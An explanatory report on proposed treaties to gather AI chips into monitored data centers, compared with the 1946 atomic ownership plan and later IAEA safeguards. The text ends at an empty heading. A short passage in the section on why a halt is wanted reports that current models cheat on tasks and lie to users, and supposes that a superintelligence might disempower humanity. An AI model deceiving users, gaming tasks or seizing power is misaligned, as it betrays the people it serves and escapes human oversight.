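# Treaties to gather AI chips into monitored data centers, and what they take from atomic control

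## What a chip-consolidation treaty is and who has proposed one

A chip-consolidation treaty is a proposed international agreement under which states would gather their artificial intelligence (AI) chips into a limited number of data centers, report those sites to an international body, and admit inspectors to check what the chips are being used for. Its purpose is to stop or slow the development of AI systems far more capable than people. No such treaty exists, but since 2023 researchers and campaigners, many at small nonprofit organizations, have written a series of proposals that lead up to one. The early proposals would limit how much computation anyone may use to build an AI model. Three later ones, published between September 2025 and July 2026, would also require the chips to be gathered into data centers.

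### Why chips

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of numbers called weights, with hundreds of billions or more in the largest models. During training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model does better at its task. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, and it doesn't change the weights. Most treaty drafters want to stop large-scale training but allow inference on existing models. This makes their job harder because the same chips do both.

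An AI chip is a processor designed mainly for training or running AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units, or GPUs, from the American company Nvidia. The drafters measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 GPU, about 990 trillion arithmetic operations per second when each number takes up 16 bits. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

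Training the biggest AI models within a few months takes thousands of chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of superhuman AI, says in its *Summary* of its draft agreement that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and that about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. A single H100 chip running at full speed would need about 320 years to do 10²⁵ operations. Sixteen would need 20 years, and 10,000 would need about 12 days. In practice chips run well below full speed, so all of these times would be longer.

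Those chips are expensive, and their production depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Sixteen H100s, which MIRI compares to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. An algorithm, by contrast, is text that anyone can copy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, quotes earlier research that describes computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that an authority can find it, keep it from people, and count it.

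Opponents of a halt also want to restrict access to chips. In *2028 AI leadership*, the AI company Anthropic calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI. It concludes that the United States should tightly enforce export controls on chips to stay ahead of China.

Chips are an imperfect proxy for danger. Researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a fixed limit in FLOP allows more capable models every year. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, expect this progress to make any fixed threshold outdated soon, and propose that a panel of experts revise it regularly. More fundamentally, the link between computation and capability is a pattern that researchers have observed across past models, and it may not continue. Scholefield and colleagues report that some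 researchers therefore want limits that also take account of a model's design, training data or estimated abilities. Each of these is harder to measure than FLOP, which is the main reason the drafts still rely on computation.

### Why anyone wants a halt

These proposals are motivated by fear of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes the usual argument. A modern AI model's behavior emerges from training rather than from code engineers write line by line, and nobody understands the weights well enough to explain why a model made a particular choice or to give it a chosen goal. Today's models already cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. A superintelligence with goals of its own might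 disempower or kill humanity, either deliberately, to keep people from building rivals to it, or as a side effect of pursuing something else, and there would be no second attempt. The proposals therefore aim to stop development until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. A pause that long would need a treaty. They estimated in 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by only the US and China would gain perhaps a couple of years.

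Many people reject the premise. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would turn out extremely badly, for instance in human extinction, so the majority put the chance lower. Scher and colleagues reply that even 10% would be intolerable, since nuclear power regulators guard against risks hundreds of times less likely. This is a fair point about how societies treat other hazards, but it is less persuasive to someone who thinks the chance is close to zero, or who accepts the danger but believes the safest course is for a careful country to build such AI first.

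### Proposals to cap training

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the demand to a general audience in Time magazine on 29 March 2023. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, was a polemic and contained no treaty text. He wanted an end to large training runs, and he wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war if necessary to prevent them. Since then, proposals for a halt have faced the question of how far states should go to enforce it.

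That November, Miotti and Wasil (2023) published the first proposal written as a treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. It would ban AI systems above one limit on computation and regulate those above a second, much lower one. States would also have to report where their large concentrations of powerful chips were, but would not have to move them. The text left the creation of an agency to check these reports for later negotiation.

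Also in 2023, the website aitreaty.org carried an open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, whose signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. They asked for four things:

- a worldwide limit on the computation behind any one model, which would fall over time as algorithms improved;
- a joint safety laboratory modeled on CERN, the European particle physics center;
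- shared access to AI models whose abilities stay within safe limits;
- a commission to monitor compliance.

Tolga Bilge, who is quoted in the letter's press release, also wrote a fuller draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. Under it, only a single international laboratory could build models above a first limit, and nobody could build models above a second, higher limit.

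Bilge and Andrea Miotti then wrote *A Narrow Path* with Dave Kasten and James Newport, and the campaign group ControlAI published it in October 2024. A treaty is only one part of its three-phase strategy. Countries would first pass laws and set up institutions to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International bodies would then keep rivalry between states from undoing those measures. Only then would scientists work toward powerful AI that stays under human control.

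The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is a milder proposal from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, which put it forward in Time in 2024 and set it out at length in the 2025 review by Scholefield and colleagues. Developers could go on training large models, subject to audits of the models and of the company's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, could order a pause if the risks became unacceptable. Making the pause depend on what the auditors find gives the proposal its political appeal, but it is also a real weakness because nobody yet knows how to write tests that reliably show a model to be safe, as Scholefield and colleagues concede.

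All of these proposals regulate an activity and leave the chips with whoever has them. The 2025 paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, a group of mostly independent researchers with one co-author from the campaign group PauseAI, goes further by proposing controls on the chips themselves. Under its "Compute Pause Button" system, chips would contain tamper-proof limits on how much computation they can perform, or would need a license to keep working. A global registry would record who holds them, and governments could restrict production and export. An authority would know where the chips were and could prevent their use in a forbidden run without having to bring them together.

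### Proposals to gather the chips

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* adds a requirement to gather chips. The draft, which this report calls the book treaty, went online in September 2025 alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its drafters write that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and that many of their numbers are guesses. The treaty would cap training, as Miotti and Wasil proposed. It would also require every state to bring any connected set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, a "covered cluster", into facilities that the state has declared to a new international agency. If the agency found that there were too many sites to monitor, it could make the state merge them.

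The book treaty's definition of superintelligence helps explain this attention to hardware. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability inspectors could not safely test for. The treaty therefore presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the training limits without the agency's permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors check how much computation developers use, which requires knowing where the chips are.

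Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the MIRI agreement in November 2025. It keeps most of the book treaty's provisions, including the threshold of 16 H100s. It would begin as a deal between the United States and China, which the two would govern and other countries would later join, whereas the book treaty would set up a worldwide organization with a council of 15 states. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such a deal does not yet exist, and they offer it as an end goal that governments could approach in stages.

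In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario of what they think governments should do. In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The two countries trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to licensed data centers, or "whitesites", where each can audit the other. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek continue to train new models at those sites, under a ceiling on capabilities that both governments raise together.

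The same physical measure can therefore serve two policies. Under the book treaty and the MIRI agreement, states gather chips to halt development. Under Plan A, they gather them to continue development slowly, partly because the AI Futures Project expects any such deal to break down eventually and wants to have solved the safety problem by then. In the discussion that followed the project's announcement, however, one co-author called Plan S, the project's sketch of a much longer halt, a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

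Gathering the chips mainly makes a cap on computation easier to verify. To verify a cap on its own, inspectors would have to establish that nobody, in any building in the world, has carried out too many operations. Once the chips are in known places, inspectors can count them, watch what runs on them, and treat any large cluster found elsewhere as a violation, whatever its owner was using it for. But the treaty also affects far more people. A cap at the level of today's largest models concerns a few dozen companies at most, whereas a rule about 16 chips would also cover university laboratories and businesses that have never trained a large model and do not intend to.

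Gathering chips also doesn't remove the problem of better algorithms. A reader of the Plan A announcement argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which controlling the big data centers would no longer help. Another answered that some 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computation, so restricting chips would slow that progress too. If the first reader is right, a chip treaty would delay superhuman AI by a few years at best unless it also restricted research, as both the book treaty and the MIRI agreement would.

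The idea of confining a dangerous technology to a few internationally supervised places goes back to at least 1946, when the United States proposed that an international authority own and run the dangerous stages of atomic energy. The plan failed, and later treaties left nuclear plants in national hands, subject to prohibitions that inspectors check. The AI proposals do not fit neatly into either model. Bilge's draft would create an international laboratory, much like the 1946 authority, that alone could build the more powerful models, but it would leave everyone else's chips where they are. The later drafts would put the chips under international monitoring but have no such laboratory. Whether gathering chips revives the idea of international ownership or only gives inspectors fewer sites to visit depends on who would own the chips, who would run them and who could switch them off.

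## The 1946 plan to own the dangerous stages of atomic energy

In January 1946, five months after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United Nations (UN) General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it to propose ways to rid national arsenals of atomic weapons. The United States, the only country that had such weapons, needed a position to take to the commission. Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the task to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed the detailed work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone.

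Seven weeks later, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed that an international body own and run every stage of atomic energy that could lead to a bomb. Historians call it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb program, it was mainly Oppenheimer's work. The consultants who wrote it had begun by looking for a workable system of inspection, as most people then did, but came to think that inspection alone could never be enough.

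### From ore to bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain very heavy atoms, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain such a reaction. Natural uranium won't explode because more than 99% of it is the isotope uranium 238, and only about 0.7% is uranium 235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. Isotopes are forms of an element that differ in weight but behave alike chemically.

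Uranium ore can be turned into bomb material in two ways. After the uranium is mined and purified, a separation plant can concentrate the uranium 235. Chemical methods don't work for this, so the plant has to exploit the tiny difference in weight between uranium 235 and uranium 238. The American separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. The other way is to put the uranium in a nuclear reactor, called a "pile" in 1946, where some of the uranium 238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. A chemical plant then extracts the plutonium. The United States made its plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State. Anyone who already has a fair amount of uranium can also use thorium, a slightly more abundant metal, to make additional explosive material.

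A country that only wants electricity takes most of these steps too. A reactor that runs on natural uranium makes plutonium even if its owner doesn't want it. If a government promised to use its plants only for power, its conduct would look the same until late in the process whether or not it meant to keep the promise.

Barnard and colleagues also wrote that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Because all production began with uranium, and rich deposits occur only under special geological conditions, an authority that controlled the ore could control every later stage. They expected this to hold for at least the next decade or two. A similar forecast about AI chips would be much less certain because algorithms are improving.

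### Why inspection alone would fail

Most people had in mind a plan to outlaw the bomb, leave mines and plants with their owners, and send in inspectors. The consultants unanimously concluded that this offered no prospect of security, partly for technical reasons. Inspectors would have to watch every stage of every route to a bomb, because no single checkpoint would be reliable enough. One estimate called for 300 inspectors at a single separation plant. Inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments and accounts, and keep track of where a country's scientists worked, probably including its students. They would also need to know as much as the operators, because they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

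Barnard and colleagues thought that people good enough to be inspectors would not want the job. They compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition squads, and thought that police work would give inspectors "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Large numbers of foreigners with legal immunities would question managers and engineers and see industrial secrets, and the consultants expected Americans to hate this as much as anyone. They also expected that sooner or later an official would threaten or bribe an inspector, or be accused of it, and a routine visit would turn into a quarrel between governments.

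The consultants gave most weight to rivalry between governments. A country with its own separation plant is always close to having a bomb, and its neighbors know it. Governments therefore suspect one another, and that suspicion gives each a reason to start a secret program. They would also compete for uranium and build up their atomic industries with war in mind. These activities would be legal, but they would undermine the agreement the inspectors were trying to protect.

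More inspectors and better instruments might answer the technical objections, but they would not answer the one about rivalry, because even a perfectly inspected plant leaves its owner close to a bomb. The rivalry objection has the least evidence behind it, though, since the consultants were predicting how states would behave under an inspectorate that had never existed. Governments later took the risk anyway, in treaties that left plants under national control. The consultants still wanted inspectors, but they wanted to reduce the job to one that inspectors could manage.

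### Making the plant itself the violation

They proposed taking the dangerous stages away from states and private firms and giving them to an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, do all the mining, and own and operate the refineries, separation plants and plutonium reactors. Anyone else's uranium mine would be illegal, so an inspector who found one would no longer need to find out what the ore was for. Barnard and colleagues called the mere opening of such a mine a "red light". The same would apply to a reactor that a government said was for electricity.

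This makes detection much easier. Inspectors need measurements, records and interviews to establish that someone is misusing a lawful plant, but they can establish that a forbidden plant exists just by finding it. The consultants admitted that a government might hide a particular mine or building, but they did not believe anyone could hide the whole chain of them needed for a program big enough to be a threat. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the country to let inspectors in.

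The ban on national plants provides the warning signal, and it would do so without an international owner. A treaty that closed every uranium mine on earth would give an equally clear signal. Some people had suggested abandoning the whole field and making further research illegal. Barnard and colleagues rejected the idea because they thought laws could not suppress curiosity, and because they expected atomic energy to bring great benefits in medicine, research and power. Keeping the technology meant that someone had to run the dangerous plants, and the consultants wanted that to be an owner with no rivals. A treaty that forbids large AI training runs doesn't need an international owner for them, but the question of ownership returns for the chips that keep running existing models.

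### An agency that builds

The Authority would have its own laboratories, design its own reactors and survey the world's geology. Barnard and colleagues considered this essential to security because an agency that only policed others would soon fall behind and fail to recognize a new route to the bomb. Separation plants were huge in 1946, for example, but physics did not require them to be, and the Authority should be the first to know of a smaller design. Research would also solve the problem of recruiting able people, who would join a growing industry, as they were then joining the airlines. An engineer who visited a power plant to give technical advice would learn more about it than an inspector who came looking for wrongdoing.

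By the same reasoning, the consultants proposed that only the Authority conduct research on atomic explosives, which would make an agency created to prevent atomic war the world's only lawful source of better bombs. They argued that ignorance of what such weapons could do was itself dangerous, and that national rivals could hardly take on the work. This is reasonable, but it makes control of the Authority very important, and they said little about that. They suggested that a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, might oversee it roughly as committees of Congress oversee American agencies, and left the charter to negotiators.

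### Dangerous and safe activities

Barnard and colleagues feared that giving the Authority a complete monopoly would disrupt ordinary industry and irritate people so much that they might stop supporting the security system. They therefore looked for activities they could safely leave to states, companies and universities. They classed an activity as dangerous if it solved, or could with small alterations solve, one of a bomb maker's three problems: obtaining the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium 235, and making a weapon from that. The table shows how they divided the activities.

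| Activity | Who would carry it out | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority | It supplies the raw material |
| Separating uranium 235 | The Authority | It produces bomb material |
| Running plutonium reactors and extraction plants | The Authority | They produce bomb material, along with usable power |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | It leads directly to weapons |
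| Using radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Anyone | Tracers are no help in making a bomb |
| Running small research reactors on "denatured" fuel | States and private bodies, under license | They contain and produce too little material |
| Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel | States and private bodies, under license and closer supervision | Making a few bombs from one reactor's fuel would take two or three years |

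The licensed reactors would run on fuel leased from the Authority, and the lease would give the Authority's staff a right to enter the plant. This safe sector would depend on the dangerous one, because only the Authority's plants could make the fuel. The consultants calculated that the Authority would have to generate about one kilowatt in its own reactors for every kilowatt from a licensed one, so an international monopoly would own about half of all atomic power.

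The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and wanted the Authority to review it constantly. If a discovery led the Authority to reclassify an activity as dangerous, it would have to take plants away from states and companies that had built them lawfully. The consultants listed this among the hard problems but did not say how to solve it, or which changes to the line would need the consent of individual states.

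### Denaturing and its limits

Both kinds of licensed reactor depended on denaturing, which means mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element to make it unsuitable as an explosive but still usable as fuel. Uranium 238 does this for uranium 235. Because the two isotopes are chemically alike, no ordinary chemical process can separate them.

When the government published the report at the end of March 1946, much of the public discussion overrated denaturing. General Leslie Groves, who headed the bomb project, called together twelve of its scientists, including Oppenheimer, to correct the impression. Their statement came out on 9 April in a press release, the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They explained that a country would need plants of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller, to undo denaturing. Building them and processing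 enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. A country that already had such plants would need only some months. For some materials, denaturing would make a bomb much weaker but not impossible.

The scientists still expected denaturing to help, but warned against counting on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no separation plants were ready to operate. A government that had secretly built one, in violation of the ban on national separation plants, could use it on the fuel from its licensed power reactors. The safety of the "safe" half of the industry therefore depended on how well the Authority policed the dangerous half.

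### Where the plants would stand

The Authority's plants would have to stand on some country's soil, and that country might seize them. Barnard and colleagues did not think the Authority could defend the plants, since a UN guard would be little more than a token. They proposed that the charter include a plan to spread plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a strategic balance. In 1946 the main American plants and the bomb laboratory were all in the United States, and other countries could only trust American intentions or start secret programs of their own. Once several countries had similar plants, a government that seized those on its territory would gain little, because the others could seize theirs.

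A seizure would also be obvious. Barnard and colleagues estimated that the government responsible would then need a year or more to produce enough weapons to influence a war. To lengthen that time, the Authority would keep its stocks small and, where practical, denatured or too dilute for bombs.

The siting rule had drawbacks. Strategy would decide which countries got the big plants, regardless of which most needed the electricity. Spreading the plants also meant putting dangerous ones in countries that had none, so more governments would have plants to seize. The rule offered most to the major powers, which could expect plants of their own. A small country without plants or a protector would benefit less from knowing that if its neighbor started making bombs, the neighbor's rivals could too.

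### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

The American delegate to the UN commission was Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech of 14 June, kept most of the consultants' proposals, including the Authority's research role, its monopoly on explosives research, the licensing of safe activities and the spreading of plants. Baruch was more flexible about ownership, proposing that the Authority have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. It would have to manage the plants that made bomb material and own their output, but it would not necessarily own the plants. It would also have "dominion" over uranium and thorium, in a form that could vary between deposits.

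This change was smaller than it sounds, since the consultants had already allowed the Authority to lease deposits instead of buying them. But it did separate ownership of a plant from control of its daily operation, which the consultants had kept together. Control of operation matters more for preventing diversion, because whoever runs a separation plant knows where the material goes.

Baruch was less confident about the safety margins. He told the delegates that the public had overestimated denaturing, and that a country might make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He also demanded punishments that no great power could veto.

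Five days later the Soviet delegate replied with his own treaty. *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) proposed to start with the prohibition. States would renounce making and using atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. A US government summary in the online archive of ICAAD, a human rights group, gives the deadline as three months after ratification. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping the Security Council veto over any system of control.

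Gromyko agreed with the consultants that inspectors could not guarantee security. According to *Atomic Energy*, a July 1946 newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, he told a closed committee meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that the only real guarantee was cooperation among nations. His plan relied almost entirely on states' good faith, though the Security Council would deal with violators, by sanctions if necessary. Because inspection was weak, the Americans wanted states to give up the plants, so that less would depend on their good faith.

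### The commission's findings and the vote

While the two governments argued, the commission's scientists and delegates examined the production process stage by stage. In September its scientific committee found no technical reason to think effective control impossible. The Soviet member voted in favor but said the committee had seen too little information to draw firm conclusions.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) was less sweeping than the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The commission judged inspection enough for mines, mills and refineries, provided inspectors could go everywhere and do their own weighing and testing. At refineries, they would also need the power to halt work for stocktaking. The commission therefore did not consider international ownership of mines "mandatory". It wanted the international agency to appoint the managers of separation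 plants, plutonium extraction plants and some reactors.

The commission's reason was that inspectors could not yet rely on a material balance to detect theft at these plants. A material balance compares what enters a plant with what leaves it, and if the measurements are too rough, someone can remove material without leaving a visible gap. The commission added that the work was dangerous enough to require international management even if the measurements greatly improved. So the consultants' general distrust of rival governments still played a part, but the commission had narrowed their proposal to the few stages where inspectors were most likely to miss something.

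The commission adopted its report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Peter Kihss covered the vote in the New York Herald Tribune (reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*). Gromyko objected that removing the veto violated the UN Charter. Poland's delegate had said there was no use adopting a report before the great powers agreed on principles. His objection was reasonable, since the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By June 1948, when the Security Council debated the commission's third report, the United States itself was proposing to suspend the commission's work. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that year. In a later Assembly debate, one delegate complained that the Soviet Union was still bringing up its 1946 proposals.

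### Why it failed

One explanation is that Stalin never wanted an agreement. According to the introduction to a collection of Soviet documents, UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily believe that a deal was possible or even desirable. If they had ruled one out, no change to the wording of Baruch's plan would have produced it.

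The American terms suggest another explanation. Control of raw materials was to come first, so the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists early, while the United States could keep its bombs until a later stage. The consultants assured American readers, in a passage Soviet readers could also see, that their country would still be ahead in atomic weapons if the plan collapsed during the transition. Baruch's demand on the veto would also have removed Moscow's main protection in a UN where it had few supporters, as the December vote showed.

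The two explanations could both be true, since Stalin may have thought a deal undesirable partly because of these terms. The Soviet documents do not show whether a more even-handed offer would have changed his mind. No government ever handed over a mine or a plant, so nobody found out whether an international authority could have run them.

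## Ownership, custody and safeguards as three models of control

By the end of 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested atomic bombs, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to bargain with. That December President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan to the UN, called Atoms for Peace. Governments would give uranium and bomb material from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would pass it on to countries that wanted it for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but governments gave it little power to hold material. *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (Berkhout, 1997) reports that forty years later the agency had never used that power. It had become mainly an inspectorate and a source of technical help.

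Atomic history offers three models for controlling a dangerous technology. Under the ownership model, which the United States proposed in 1946, an international body owns the dangerous material or plants and operates them. Under the custody model, an international body physically holds the material or locks it up, while others still own it or keep the right to use it. Under the safeguards model, states and companies own and run their plants under a prohibition, and inspectors check what they declare. Only the safeguards model has operated on a large scale.

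### A ban on weapons and a check on material

The Statute of the IAEA, which opened for signature in October 1956, gave the agency the job of spreading atomic energy and ensuring, as far as it could, that its help was not used for military purposes. Its inspectors would visit projects it had assisted and any others for which governments requested safeguards. The Statute did not require a country that built a reactor on its own to accept inspections.

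The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made inspection compulsory for most of its members. In Article II, every member except five recognized nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In Article III, the same members accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Suppliers also promise not to export such material, or the equipment for making it, to countries without weapons unless safeguards apply.

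The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country without nuclear weapons enrich uranium or extract plutonium, provided it reports the material and doesn't put it in a bomb. The 1946 plan would have reserved both activities for an international authority. Under the treaty, an inspector who finds a separation plant still has to find out whether the government declared it and where its product went.

The IAEA negotiates a safeguards agreement with each country from a model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (IAEA, 1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Its main tool is material accountancy, which resembles a bank audit. The country divides its plants into zones called material balance areas, in which operators can measure whatever enters and leaves. It sends the IAEA an opening inventory and then monthly reports of any changes.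 At intervals the operator measures what is physically there, and the difference from the books is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory

Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. They also put cameras and seals on stores and equipment. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a container, though seals don't prevent this.

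The material unaccounted for is rarely zero, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. If a plant processes 5,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 50 kilograms, and inspectors might not be able to tell a smaller theft from a measurement error. This weakness led the UN commission in 1946 to ask for international managers at such plants. INFCIRC/153 leaves the existing managers in place, requires the IAEA to give the limits of accuracy with every figure, and relies on cameras and seals to help detect thefts that measurements could miss.

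### How much, and how soon

The IAEA judges a loss against the amount of material a bomb requires. Its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium 235), it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium 235. These figures allow for waste in manufacturing. The 50 kilograms of uncertainty in the example is about six significant quantities.

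The stated objective of safeguards is the "timely detection" of a diversion of that size, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. What counts as timely depends on how long a government would need to turn the diverted material into metal parts for a bomb. The glossary gives these estimates:

| Starting material | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
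| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either material inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium 235 | 3 to 12 months |

The estimates are cautious in that they assume the government has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The time they estimate is one part of what arms control specialists call breakout time, which runs from when a party first breaks the rules until it reaches the forbidden result. Inspectors who visit at intervals shorter than the breakout time can catch a violation before it succeeds, but other governments must then act in the time that remains, which could be a few days with plutonium metal.

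### What the inspectors may not do

INFCIRC/153 limits inspectors' access and powers, which avoids much of the resentment that the consultants of 1946 had expected foreign inspectors to cause. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to points that the IAEA and the government have agreed in advance. They usually give a day to a week of notice, although they may make some visits unannounced. A government can reject individual inspectors. Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to a plant's staff.

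INFCIRC/153 limits routine inspection of a reactor to 50 inspector-days a year. The limit is higher for a plant that handles large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but it can be as low as 450 inspector-days, or a year and a half of one person's work. The 1946 estimate, by comparison, was 300 inspectors. INFCIRC/153 also exempts mines, which the 1946 plan would have controlled first. And it lets a government take material out of safeguards while using it for a military purpose other than weapons, such as fueling submarines.

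Those limits made the system acceptable to governments but also made it hard for inspectors to detect activity that a country had not declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material and reported nothing missing. After the war, they discovered that Iraq had been working to enrich uranium at undeclared plants. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), said the system's limitations became prominent after the war. Inspectors did better in North Korea, where their samples showed in 1992 that the country had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. But North Korea refused them access to suspected waste sites, later left the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

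Inspectors could use the accounting system to check whether a declaration was correct, but not whether it was complete. The IAEA began work on this problem in 1993, and in 1997 it adopted a model for an Additional Protocol, an agreement that a country can add to its safeguards agreement. A country that does so reports more of its nuclear activities, including its uranium mines, and gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA also began to assess each country's nuclear industry as a whole instead of plant by plant.

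The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries in 2024 (Nuclear Engineering International, *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). In India, Israel and Pakistan, which have weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, safeguards apply only to particular items. The five recognized weapon states volunteer some of their facilities for safeguards and can withdraw material from those facilities. No one knows how many other countries would have built bombs without safeguards, and the IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" in its glossary.

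### Custody of surplus plutonium

*International Plutonium Management*, a 1977 article in the IAEA's bulletin, acknowledged another problem that even perfect accounting would not solve. Safeguards required countries to account for their plutonium but did not stop them from accumulating it. A country with a store of plutonium from reprocessing, the chemical treatment of used reactor fuel, could quickly make bombs without breaking any rule until the last few weeks, much as the consultants of 1946 had feared.

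The Statute already contained a remedy in Article XII.A.5, which lets the IAEA require a country to deposit with it any plutonium or enriched uranium from reprocessing that the country does not need for research or for reactors it has or is building. The IAEA must return the material promptly when the country asks for it for those uses. Another article requires the IAEA to guard its stores against seizure and to spread them around the world so that no country or region has too much, which was also the idea behind the 1946 siting plan.

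In December 1978 the IAEA's Director General convened a group of experts to work out how to use the power of deposit. They spent three years on one scheme, as de Montmollin (1983) recounts in *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage*. In early 1982, a group of developing countries proposed a looser one, and three other countries answered with a stricter one. The experts sent all three to the IAEA's board without recommending any.

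The experts could not agree on how much plutonium counted as surplus, where to store it, or when to release it. According to Berkhout, they mainly disputed whether the IAEA could refuse to return plutonium if it doubted that the use would be peaceful. In the loosest scheme, countries would register their surplus voluntarily and get it back immediately on request. This would hardly lengthen breakout time, though an unexpected request would serve as a warning. In the strictest scheme, all plutonium would stay under IAEA control, and a government would have to explain what it wanted the material for. This would give real protection, but a country that planned to run its power stations on plutonium would depend on foreign officials' approval.

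None of the schemes was carried out. Berkhout says these and similar plans failed mainly because governments thought the gain in security would not make up for the loss of sovereignty. They argued that safeguards and their own guards were enough. Meanwhile the surplus grew, and by 1997 the world had about 150 tonnes of separated civilian plutonium, or nearly 19,000 significant quantities.

Potential savings did not persuade governments to share plants either. An IAEA study in 1977 found that regional centers for reprocessing and related work could cut costs to between a half and a third for many countries starting small programs. But within two years Britain and France had won the big reprocessing contracts, and other countries could buy the service from them. Sovereignty was therefore not the only obstacle, because a shared plant also has to offer something that governments cannot get more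 easily elsewhere.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

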